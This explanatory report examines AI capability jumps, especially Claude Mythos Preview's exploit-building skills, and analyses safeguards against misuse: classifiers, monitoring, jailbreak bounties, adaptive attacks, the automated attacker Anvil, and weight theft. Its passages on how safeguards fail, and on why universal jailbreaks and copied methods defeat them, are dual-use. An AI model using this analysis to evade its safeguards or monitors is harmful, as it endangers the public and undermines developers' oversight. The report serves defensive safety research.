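- **A real jump.** The new model is much more capable than anyone would have predicted from earlier ones.
- **A pass-or-fail effect.** Ability has risen steadily, but the test gives credit only for complete success, so the score stays near zero for a long time and then climbs quickly.
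- **Missed elicitation.** The older model could already do the task with better instructions or tools, and the testers did not find this out.

Testers can check for the last two. A test that gives partial credit will show whether the ability rose steadily, and running the older model again with the newer tools will show whether earlier testers missed it. If the jump still appears after both checks, it is probably real.

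### The emergence debate

In 2022 and 2023, when models were much weaker, researchers argued about sudden gains in capability. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. For example, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 got almost no short arithmetic problems right until they reached about 13 billion parameters, a measure of model size.

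Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps came from how the tests were scored. In a large collection of tests, they traced more than 92% of the apparent jumps to two scoring rules that gave no credit for a nearly correct answer. When they gave GPT-3 credit for partly correct answers, its arithmetic scores rose smoothly with model size.

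A short calculation shows how this works. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, a mistake at any step ruins it, and the mistakes are independent. The chance of finishing is the reliability of each step raised to the power of 20:

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 20 steps |
| --- | --- |
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Going from 90% to 99% accuracy means making a tenth as many errors, but that improvement may have happened gradually over several models. A tester who recorded only completed tasks would see very little progress at first and then a great deal.

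Schaeffer and colleagues were probably right about most of the 2022 examples. This is not very reassuring for safety, though, because someone attacking a computer network may gain nothing from completing 17 of 20 steps. A steady rise in ability can therefore still cause an abrupt rise in danger. Wei similarly replied to the critics that, for many tasks, only the exact answer is useful.

When an attacker can retry, the danger starts rising earlier and rises less abruptly. At a success rate of 12% per attempt, an attacker who can make 18 independent attempts has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. If a single failure would alert the victim, the attacker has to wait for a much more reliable model.

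### What Mythos Preview could do

An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to do something the program's owner did not allow, such as taking control of the program. Finding a flaw and building an exploit for it are separate skills, and Mythos Preview improved most clearly at building exploits.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's own experiments. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, which Mozilla then fixed. Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 to build exploits for these flaws, and the model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and got partway on 29 more attempts.

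Most public tests of this skill were too easy to measure the new model. University researchers published two harder ones within weeks, and *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firefox: working exploits | 2, in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| ExploitGym: exploits using the intended flaw, out of 898 tasks | 15 | 157 |
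| ExploitBench: full control, out of 41 flaws in the engine that runs web code in Chrome | 0 | 21 |
| Anthropic's open-source tests: full control, from about 7,000 starting points | 0 | 10 |

Anthropic's staff ran the Claude models on both of the new tests, and ExploitBench's creators verified the results on theirs.

Carlini and colleagues say Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to do this, and they attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. That seems plausible, since building an exploit uses many of the same skills as fixing a bug. If so, a developer can't assume that a dangerous ability is absent just because nobody trained for it.

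The pass-or-fail effect probably explains part of the Firefox result. Suppose an exploit takes 20 steps and the success rate rises from 1% to 50%. The reliability of each step would then rise from about 79% to about 97%. That sounds like a smaller change, but the model would still make only a sixth as many errors.

Tests with partial credit also show jumps at some levels and smaller gains at others. Anthropic grades crashes in open-source programs on a five-level scale, and Mythos Preview caused at least twice as many minor crashes as Opus 4.6. At the highest level, full control of the program, the count rose from zero to ten.

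ExploitBench divides the work of exploiting browser flaws into 16 abilities and checks each one automatically. All the models could trigger the flaws, but only those since Opus 4.6 got any further. The next obstacle was the sandbox, a barrier that stops a flaw in one part of the browser from exposing the rest. Cheng and colleagues call this a "capability cliff" because Mythos Preview got past it in over half of the cases and no other model could do so reliably. Giving partial credit doesn't smooth out this jump, because the obstacle is in the software under attack, not in the scoring.

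Missed elicitation seems to explain little of the difference, because every model in ExploitBench's main comparison used the same tools. Only one other model on its leaderboard gained full control. It did so for 2 of the 41 flaws, and its operators used a private set of tools.

Mythos Preview looks much closer to the trend on one measure. Anthropic adds up how much simulated money each model can steal from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Mythos Preview stole $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model. The totals for Anthropic's recent models had been doubling every 0.7 months, so this lead equals less than three weeks of progress at that rate. But the model successfully attacked all 12 contracts, so the test had little room to show a larger lead.

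### How far ahead of the trend was it?

The research organisation Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of which measure the ability to build exploits, into one index. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Mythos Preview is about 7 months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. It estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

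Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 about two months earlier. If Opus 4.6 was on the trend, Anthropic's models gained roughly nine months' worth of progress in those two months. Even at the low end of Epoch AI's interval, the gain would be five months' worth.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model separately. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes a step up from earlier models in a field that was already improving rapidly. Epoch AI reports that on one of AISI's simulated networks, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model failed all 10.

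Some sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that this was because several tests were so easy that both models scored near the maximum, and because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April.

### The weaker evidence on finding flaws

Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, including one 27 years old. Some outside evidence looks just as striking. Epoch AI's count of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations rose to 2.4 times its 2025 average in April and 3.6 times in May.

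However, the rise may reflect greater effort more than greater ability. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for this work through Project Glasswing, its programme for defending important software, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if people had spent as much on running them. The security company AISLE claims that some small models that anyone can download recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. But recognising a flaw in a selected piece of code is easier than finding it among millions of lines, which weakens this evidence.

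The result for curl, a widely used program for transferring data, is better counter-evidence. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI tools to check the code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it found problems in a more advanced way than the earlier tools.

It's only one program, and there may have been little left to find in it. Even so, Epoch AI seems right to conclude that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was mainly that it judged their severity better and raised fewer false alarms. A model can therefore be far ahead of the trend in one skill and close to it in a related one, and a single overall score would hide the difference.

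### Did the scaling policy require Anthropic to withhold it?

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's published account of its tests on the model, states in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". It attributes the decision largely to the model's cybersecurity skills.

Cyberattack was not among the policy's thresholds either, since the February revision had dropped all mention of cyber operations. For each threshold in the policy, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe remained low or very low. It judged that the risk from novel weapons would stay that way even if it released the model to everyone. Anthropic reported its tests of cyberattack skills in a separate section, which it added because the model was so good at cyberattacks.

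Anthropic's thresholds would therefore have allowed it to release Mythos Preview with its usual protections against weapons misuse. To its credit, it acted on its own judgement instead, but a decision like this is easier to reverse under commercial pressure than a written commitment. OpenAI and Google DeepMind do have cyberattack thresholds, so a similar jump at either company might have triggered its safeguards.

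The jump was also partly foreseeable, because Anthropic saw early signs during training that the model would be very capable. For the first time, it spent 24 hours testing a model's behaviour before allowing widespread use by staff. Staff began using early versions widely on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. A test run only just before public release would have come too late to catch any risk from that internal use.

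### Abilities that testers miss, and gains after training

A model's capabilities can also appear to jump when someone finds a better way to use it. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to a set of arithmetic word problems. This raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 from 18% to 79% without any change to the model.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed many such improvements, including better instructions, access to tools such as a web browser, software that helps a model plan and check its work, and a small amount of further training. To compare them, the researchers estimated how much more computing power the original training would have needed for the same gain. Most of the improvements were equivalent to more than a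 fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold one. Any further training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

These figures come from older models and may not hold for current ones. But if they are roughly right, one improvement could have used up most or all of the sixfold buffer that Anthropic's policy required until October 2024.

The gap between the early and April versions of Mythos Preview is newer evidence of how much a model can gain late in its development. Anthropic ran some of its slower biology tests, including trials with human participants, on an earlier version because they took too long to run on the final one. It relied on automated tests to check that the two versions were comparable. That check is less reliable when a model is near the top score, because two versions with different abilities can then get similar results.

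Anthropic also admits that it found oversights late in the process that could have led it to underestimate the model. In the biology tests, its staff did try to bring out the model's full ability by removing its safeguards, giving it tools and revising their instructions after failures. But testers can't try every method that outsiders will later invent.

This makes gains after release harder to catch than the Mythos Preview jump. A developer has an obvious occasion to run tests when it builds a new model, but not when a user writes better software around an old one. Such gains can be small, as when the private tools on ExploitBench took one model from no successes to two out of 41, but they can also be as large as the one Kojima and colleagues found.

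### Faster progress uses up the margin too

Even without a jump, a model can reach a threshold sooner than expected if progress speeds up. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models have been improving at about twice their earlier pace. Suppose a model would have reached a threshold in a year at the old pace. At twice that pace, it gets there in six months, so a developer that tests every three months has two rounds of tests instead of four to notice the threshold approaching.

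Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimate fell to 1.4 times the old pace when METR included other companies' models, and ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the tests. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

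The blogger nostalgebraist reads the same trend differently. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, he or she argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up only once, by a factor of about two. OpenAI did so in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and Anthropic followed in late 2025. On this view, Anthropic may simply have benefited later from the same technique. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this some support, since it found strong evidence of acceleration in three of its four measures of overall progress and credits reasoning models.

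dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos Preview, which belonged to a new and larger family of models. Progress after the jump was about 1.6 times as fast as before it. This fits the data quite well, but so do other lines, because the chart has few points.

The best testing schedule depends on which explanation is correct. If Anthropic made a single leap by moving to larger models, it could prepare for the next one by testing more often during training when it scales up again. If AI is speeding up research, each interval between tests will contain more progress than the last, and a fixed schedule will gradually become too slow.

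### How often do gains outrun the tests?

Nobody appears to have counted how often a model's capabilities jump past a threshold between tests, and the available evidence supports only a rough answer. Epoch AI's cybersecurity trend covers about a year and a half. In that time, only Mythos Preview was clearly more than six months ahead of the trend, and six months is the longest gap Anthropic allows between Risk Reports. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, which only matches the shortest gap between reports.

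Anthropic's next models were smaller improvements. Mythos 5, which came out in June, was only modestly better at cyberattack tasks. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic described Model 2, a later internal model, as a noticeable improvement but a smaller leap than Mythos Preview. By dprkay's estimate, Model 2 was about three weeks of progress ahead of the public model at the time.

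Jumps larger than the gap between tests therefore seem uncommon, but one case in a year and a half is too little evidence for a reliable rate. Anthropic does not rule out another such jump. Its August 2026 Risk Report warns about sudden change with scale, and the warning applies to the report's argument that misaligned models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. That argument relies partly on experience with earlier models, which would be a poor guide after a sudden change.

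Other jumps may have gone unnoticed. Cyberattack skills are unusually easy to measure because a computer can check whether an exploit works, but the public tests were still too easy when Mythos Preview arrived. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., METR, 2026) finds that abilities useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure. In biology, where trials with people are slow, a jump could go unrecognised for months, so there have probably been more jumps than the known cases.

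## Do safeguards against misuse weaken gradually or fail all at once?

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public, but on 9 June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use, and differs mainly in having much stronger safeguards. Safeguards like these usually weaken gradually against a single attacker, since better ones take longer to beat, but they can fail almost at once against the public as a whole, because one person who finds a general method can share it with everyone else.

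### What each layer stops

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes several layers of protection, none of them perfect alone, and borrows the nuclear engineers' term for the arrangement, defence in depth. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, applies the same term to a similar set. Four layers deal with misuse:

| Layer | How it works | What it mainly stops |
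| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained refusals | The model learns in training to decline dangerous requests | People who ask directly |
| Input and output classifiers | Smaller models screen requests and answers during the conversation and block some of them | Dangerous exchanges that the main model would have allowed |
| Account monitoring | Software looks for misuse after the model has answered, and staff review the worst cases | Repeated attempts and large campaigns |
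| Access limits | Only vetted users get a version with fewer safeguards | Strangers who want the most dangerous abilities |

Anthropic builds a margin into its classifiers by having them block some requests that are probably harmless, as well as harmful and ambiguous ones. It made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A minor jailbreak gets one of these probably harmless requests past the classifiers. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them.

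The band protects against small failures, because a user who gets slightly past the classifier gains very little. It protects much less against a universal jailbreak, which makes the classifier misjudge even the worst requests. It also blocks a lot of legitimate work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company later moved its biology classifier's boundary to block many fewer harmless requests.

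*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system in which Claude briefly assesses each conversation right after it responds and gives it a priority score for human review. The system flags 94% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rates as high priority, and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 10 million conversations included 1,000 high-priority ones, the system would flag 940 of those and about 100,000 harmless ones, so reviewers would have to rely on the scores to decide which to read.

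Access limits depend on knowing who the user is. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that Anthropic is expanding a programme that gives vetted security professionals models with fewer safeguards. But when the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users.

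### Fixed tests and adaptive attacks

Developers often test a defence against a fixed list of attacks that worked on earlier models. An adaptive attacker instead studies the defence and uses the result of each attempt to revise the attack until it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences this way. For most of them, the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

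| Kind of defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
| --- | --- |
| Extra instructions in the prompt | above 95% against all three |
| Further training on known attacks | 96–100% against all three |
| Separate filters | above 90% against three, 71% against the fourth |
| Hidden checks that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | 76% against one, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked; the other failed in every case |

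One of the trained defences let through 2% of attacks on a standard fixed test and 96% of adaptive attacks. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers. On selected defences and scenarios, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the humans collectively succeeded every time.

Most of the 12 defences target prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material the model reads. That is a different problem from a user who wants help with a weapon, but the two defences aimed mainly at jailbreaks did no better. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers ample computing power, because they were testing whether each defence could be broken at all, not how hard it was to break. They still think filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

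The study is strong evidence that fixed tests mislead, but weaker evidence about how much protection a defence gives in practice. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) also argues that fixed tests mislead, because a detector that scores 10% better on one is typically no harder to evade. It cites an earlier study in which adaptive attacks beat all eight defences tested, each more than half the time. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that defences for AI systems that browse the web have had little adaptive testing so far.

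Fixed attacks have almost stopped working on newer models. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) describes hundreds of thousands of automated attempts covering 7,826 harmful requests, with three other models voting on whether each apparent success was real. (A red team attacks a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.) Both models resisted most of the attacks. Older tricks for disguising a request rarely worked, and most of the successful attacks were adaptive.

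### How long it takes people to break the best safeguards

Anthropic's classifiers have had the most public testing. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a prototype withstood thousands of hours of human attempts to find a universal jailbreak, but refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run. An updated version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38%. The accompanying paper, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that graders judged answers against a list of topics a useful answer would cover, and that a model that only hinted at something forbidden did not count as broken.

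Anthropic then invited the public to try. For a week in February 2025, participants had to get past eight levels, each with a question about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear topics. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats. Four teams passed all eight levels and shared $55,000. One team used a universal jailbreak, another used a borderline universal one, and two used several separate jailbreaks.

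UK AISI, which also tested Mythos Preview, reports that people spent more than 3,700 hours attacking these classifiers and fully succeeded only once. The institute later beat them with a fully automated attack that needed to see only whether the system had blocked each request.

Anthropic had meanwhile built a successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Its testers included two government institutes. According to Blockchain News, Anthropic announced that 1,700 hours of attempts had produced no universal jailbreak.

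UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on tests of several companies' systems since November 2023, found universal jailbreaks in every system tested. But the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart, from minutes to several hours according to Computer Weekly. Davies, a member of the institute, also reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that testers always succeeded but needed much more effort. The rise doesn't apply everywhere, since protection still varies between companies, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

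A 40-fold rise is a large improvement, but it looks like safeguards are gradually getting stronger, not that they have become impossible to break. Several hours of a specialist's time is still not much for a well-funded group. The hours needed also depend heavily on who is attacking, so they are difficult to convert into a safety margin.

### What automation changed in 2026

By 2026, human testers were struggling to find serious flaws in Anthropic's classifiers in the time available. In one biology bug bounty (a programme that pays outsiders to report flaws), they spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a serious jailbreak for one of the eight test questions and weaker ones for three more. In a cybersecurity test, two outside teams spent over 225 hours and 42,000 requests without finding a universal jailbreak.

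Judged by these results alone, the safeguards seemed close to holding. Anthropic then tried an automated system called Anvil, in which many copies of Claude attack the safeguards in parallel and learn from the responses. Anthropic compared Anvil with the bounties it had run on its biological-weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September 2026.

The comparison covered eight questions for each of three generations of classifier, making 24 cases. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* reports that Anvil beat the best human result in 23 cases and matched it in the other. Anvil took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had stayed open for weeks or months.

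Anthropic published more detail in November, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026) summarises it. The main results for the other kinds of misuse were:

| Test | People | Anvil |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberattack tasks on protected models, 24 combinations of task and model | tried 22 and reported success in 11 | succeeded in all 24, each within 0.5–3.5 hours |
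| Getting a model to reveal its hidden reasoning | about 102,200 requests before the first serious leak | 435 requests |

Anthropic rejected nine of the 11 human successes because the teams had used a less protected model for some of the work. That rule makes sense for measuring one model's safeguards, but a real attacker wouldn't follow it, so the full count of 11 may better reflect the actual danger.

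Anthropic's previous automated system completed 75 of 124 cyberattack tasks. With a similar budget, Anvil completed 118. The share of tasks that the safeguards prevented fell from 40% to 5% because the attacker had improved. A measurement of resistance made with the older system would have been badly outdated as soon as someone built Anvil. Anvil also succeeds more often when it runs on a stronger Claude model, so each new model may weaken the safeguards on existing ones.

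Even so, the safeguards raised the number of messages needed for a cyberattack task by up to 28 times. Most tasks took 100 to 1,000 messages without safeguards and 1,000 to 10,000 with them.

Anvil probably overstates what an outsider can do today. It appears to have tools for reading the classifiers' scores, which outsiders normally can't see, although UK AISI's automated attack didn't use them. It also needs a capable model that will carry out the attack. When Anthropic switched on the attacking model's own safeguards, they blocked 97% of the sessions, 85% of them at the first request. A criminal building something similar would need a capable model without such safeguards, which is one reason stolen or freely downloadable weights matter.

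Automation hasn't made human testers unnecessary either. Anthropic sorted the attacks into 54 types. Both people and Anvil found 30 of them, only people found 18, and only Anvil found six. The types that only people found tended to be less effective, but a developer relying on Anvil alone would have missed a third of the types.

### One attacker and many

If 500 people attack a model independently and each has a 1% chance of getting past its safeguards, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99.3%. The chance that all of them fail is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. A 1% chance is plausible, since four teams won Anthropic's 2025 challenge out of 339 participants.

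| Chance for each attacker | 50 attackers | 500 attackers | 5,000 attackers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 39% | 99.3% | almost certain |
| 0.1% | 5% | 39% | 99.3% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |

Making a safeguard ten times as hard to beat offsets only a tenfold increase in attackers. A popular model has millions of users, so the right-hand column is more relevant than the left even if only a small share of them try to beat the safeguard.

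The chance of at least one success rises smoothly as a safeguard gets weaker, but sharing a successful method creates a cliff edge. Before anyone finds a universal jailbreak, the dangerous ability is out of nearly everyone's reach. Soon after someone publishes one, the ability is available to people who had almost no chance of finding the method themselves, even though the model and its safeguards haven't changed.

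How much harm a failed safeguard allows depends on what the model can do. A universal jailbreak for a weak model gives people little that they couldn't find elsewhere. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) concludes that the model Astra meets the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity because, with the right tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. A jailbreak that worked only moderately well on such a model could do more harm than one that worked perfectly on an older model.

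Anthropic's draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, proposed in a post on Fable 5's safeguards, takes both points into account. It has five levels, each several times more serious than the one below. The rating depends on how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. A method known only to a trusted researcher scores zero on the last measure and a public one gets the full score, so a jailbreak's severity rating can rise overnight if the method is published.

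The calculation assumes that attackers act independently, but real attackers don't. Many of them try the same published tricks, so 500 people try fewer distinct methods than the calculation assumes, and if no general method exists, no number of attackers will find one. But attackers also build on each other's partial successes, which makes success more likely. UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, so a developer shouldn't assume that its own system has none.

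Some people who find a flaw report it for a reward instead of publishing it, and others may keep or sell it. It can also be hard for outsiders to tell whether a published claim is real. After Fable 5's release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of what looked like useful answers on explosives and cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that this did not show a jailbreak of the model's safety systems, according to SecurityWeek.

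### Can one method beat several layers?

Suppose a model's trained refusals miss 10% of harmful requests, and its input and output classifiers each miss 5%. If the misses are independent, only one harmful request in 4,000 gets past all three. A tester using a varied list of harmful requests might measure a rate close to that. But an adaptive attacker searches specifically for requests that all three layers miss, and needs to find only a few.

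Such requests probably exist. Refusals and classifiers both depend on neural networks judging text, so a wording that misleads one may mislead the other. Nasr and colleagues found that adaptive attacks got past the main model and every filter they tested, even several filters combined. They conclude that stacking more filters does not fix the underlying problem. Anvil's cyberattack results suggest the same about commercial safeguards, since Anvil had to get the model to do the work without setting off the classifiers.

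Using Claude to assess its own conversations could let two safeguards fail together, because a prompt that misleads the model into treating a request as harmless may mislead it again when it reviews the conversation. The 94% detection rate doesn't rule this out, because it measures agreement with another classifier and leaves out anything that both missed. However, Zhang and colleagues report that since June the system has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, so its results don't simply duplicate theirs.

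*Beyond Pattern Matching* recommends layers that work by different mechanisms and use information that an attacker can't easily change, such as where a piece of text came from. That seems right, and account history is probably the best example for misuse. Rewording a request changes the text a classifier processes, but not the record of a thousand blocked requests from the same account the day before. A fourth text classifier would add less because the same rewording might get past it too, just as a flood that disables three generators in a basement would probably disable a fourth.

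Layers can also fail together because of how a company sets them up. Anthropic left the filters off its contractors' chats for eleven months, so misusing those chats would not have required getting past them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes a flaw that led the company to restructure its safeguards, because a patch for one attack would have left the same weakness open to others.

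### Can developers patch faster than attackers search?

The main argument in the developers' favor is that jailbreaks take effort to find and can be fixed. Finding one is harder than it used to be, and the search can expose the attacker. A developer can also update a classifier for all users at once, whereas a nuclear operator can't move its generators uphill after the wave has arrived.

Fable 5's first weeks show that patching a safeguard can be quick and effective but can also hinder legitimate use. The US government's order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to identify several software flaws and show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and it restored access on 1 July, less than three weeks after suspending it. The new classifier also interrupts ordinary coding work more often.

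Anthropic says the bypass was minor and that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. The safeguards had therefore failed slightly, but the government responded abruptly and cut off everyone. This episode supports Anthropic's argument that a shared severity scale would have helped.

Patches look better on fixed tests than they do in use. Anthropic measured improvements to the classifiers that protect hidden reasoning in three ways. The patches helped by all three measures, but the fixed test greatly overstated how much. On that test, the share of known attacks that got through fell from 31.5% to 0.4%, an almost 80-fold improvement. But Anvil needed only about three times as many requests as before. In real traffic, successful extractions fell from 18.6% to 8.1% on one model and from 33.8% to zero on another, though other changes made at the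 same time may explain part of that.

Monitoring is most useful while an attacker is still searching for a way past the safeguards. Suppose each blocked request gives the developer a 0.1% chance of catching the account. Monitoring would catch an attacker who has 3,000 requests blocked during the search about 95% of the time, unless the attacker spreads them over many accounts. Someone who copies the finished method and has only ten requests blocked would be caught about 1% of the time. Monitoring therefore makes the method much harder to discover but does little to stop people from using it afterwards, until the developer learns what it looks like and searches for it.

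### Which safeguards degrade and which collapse?

Account monitoring mostly weakens gradually. If it misses one abuser, it can still catch the next, but it misses more as misuse becomes better hidden or spreads over more accounts. Access limits also tend to fail one user at a time. A dishonest partner or a stolen login exposes everything that user can reach, which may be a lot, but doesn't open the model to the public. A flaw in the login system itself could break the limits for many users at once.

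Trained refusals and classifiers are the layers most likely to fail all at once. Narrow jailbreaks weaken them gradually because each unlocks one behaviour, and the early failures are fairly harmless because these layers block a wide band of requests. But once a universal jailbreak is public, they stop protecting against anyone who has read it. Anthropic's results suggest that a well-equipped attacker can now find serious jailbreaks in hours or days, so a developer shouldn't assume that such jailbreaks will be rare.

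If a model runs only on the developer's computers, a collapse of its safeguards lasts until the developer notices and fixes it. If a method for bypassing the classifiers spreads in a day and the fix takes two weeks, the public has 13 days of access to whatever the classifiers were blocking. That may be tolerable for help with ordinary hacking, because defenders can repair much of the damage afterwards. It is much less tolerable for help with a biological weapon, because a single complete set of instructions stays useful after the patch. The developer also can't patch copies of the model that it doesn't control.

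## What protection remains once model weights are stolen or released?

Most of the safeguards in the last section work only while the model runs on the developer's computers. Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model somewhere else, with no classifiers and no account for the developer to ban. The only protection left is whatever the developer trained into the weights, and people can often remove that with a little further training.

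| Protection | Where it works | What happens when someone else runs the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input and output classifiers | Developer's servers | Gone, unless the new operator chooses to run them |
| Account monitoring, bans and access limits | Developer's servers | Gone |
| Patches, or withdrawing the model | Developer's servers | They reach only the developer's own copies |
| Trained refusals | The weights | Present at first, but usually cheap to remove |
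| Dangerous material left out of training | The weights | Still missing, though a user can supply some of it |

Developers can't undo the theft or release of model weights, because anyone who has the files can copy them without limit. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible". A developer can eventually fix a jailbreak, but not a copied model. The danger from a copy rises when somebody finds a better way to use the model, and falls when defenders repair the software it could attack.

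### RAND's five security levels

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids nearly all the cost of building it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites an estimate of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4, and less than half a US cent to generate a thousand tokens, or about 750 words. At that price, $100 pays for at least 15 million words. The figures are old, but training a frontier model still costs vastly more than running it.

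RAND consulted about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It lists 38 ways to attack a developer's weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff to an armed break-in. It then defines five security levels by the attackers that each should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted attacks |
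| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Skilled individuals, capable groups with other priorities |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Many intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of attacks such a state cares most about |

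RAND describes a system at any of the first four security levels as one that can "likely thwart" its attackers. For the fifth level, SL5, it says only that someone could plausibly claim the system can do this.

In 2024 RAND judged that no developer could yet reach SL5. That level would require keeping the weights, except for the copies that serve customers, on a network with no outside connection, behind eight independent layers of security. Some of the necessary equipment did not exist, and RAND expected developers to need help from national security agencies. The experts disagreed most about these upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top state, so RAND's levels are a better guide to stopping criminals than to stopping states.

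Strong protection in one place doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere. A company can guard its data centre well and still lose the weights through a forgotten copy on a less secure machine.

Theft also has a cliff edge, because a model needs nearly all of its weights to work properly, so a thief who has copied half the file has very little. The size of the file helps the defender. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes. At 100 megabytes per second, a thief could copy them in under six hours. If hardware on the server limits outgoing data to 10 gigabytes a day, the same theft takes 200 days, and staff have a much better chance of noticing it. RAND includes such limits at SL4. Some of its experts considered them extremely useful, but others thought them ineffective and bad for legitimate use.

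A task force, described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, is working towards a standard for SL5, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets out a first version. This is progress, though a written standard doesn't show that anyone meets it. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, doubts that market forces will close the gap, partly because a company bears only a fraction of the harm that a stolen model could do. This seems right, because a developer's commercial reasons for keeping its weights from competitors don't grow in proportion to the number of people a thief could hurt.

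### What developers claim, and what attackers have taken

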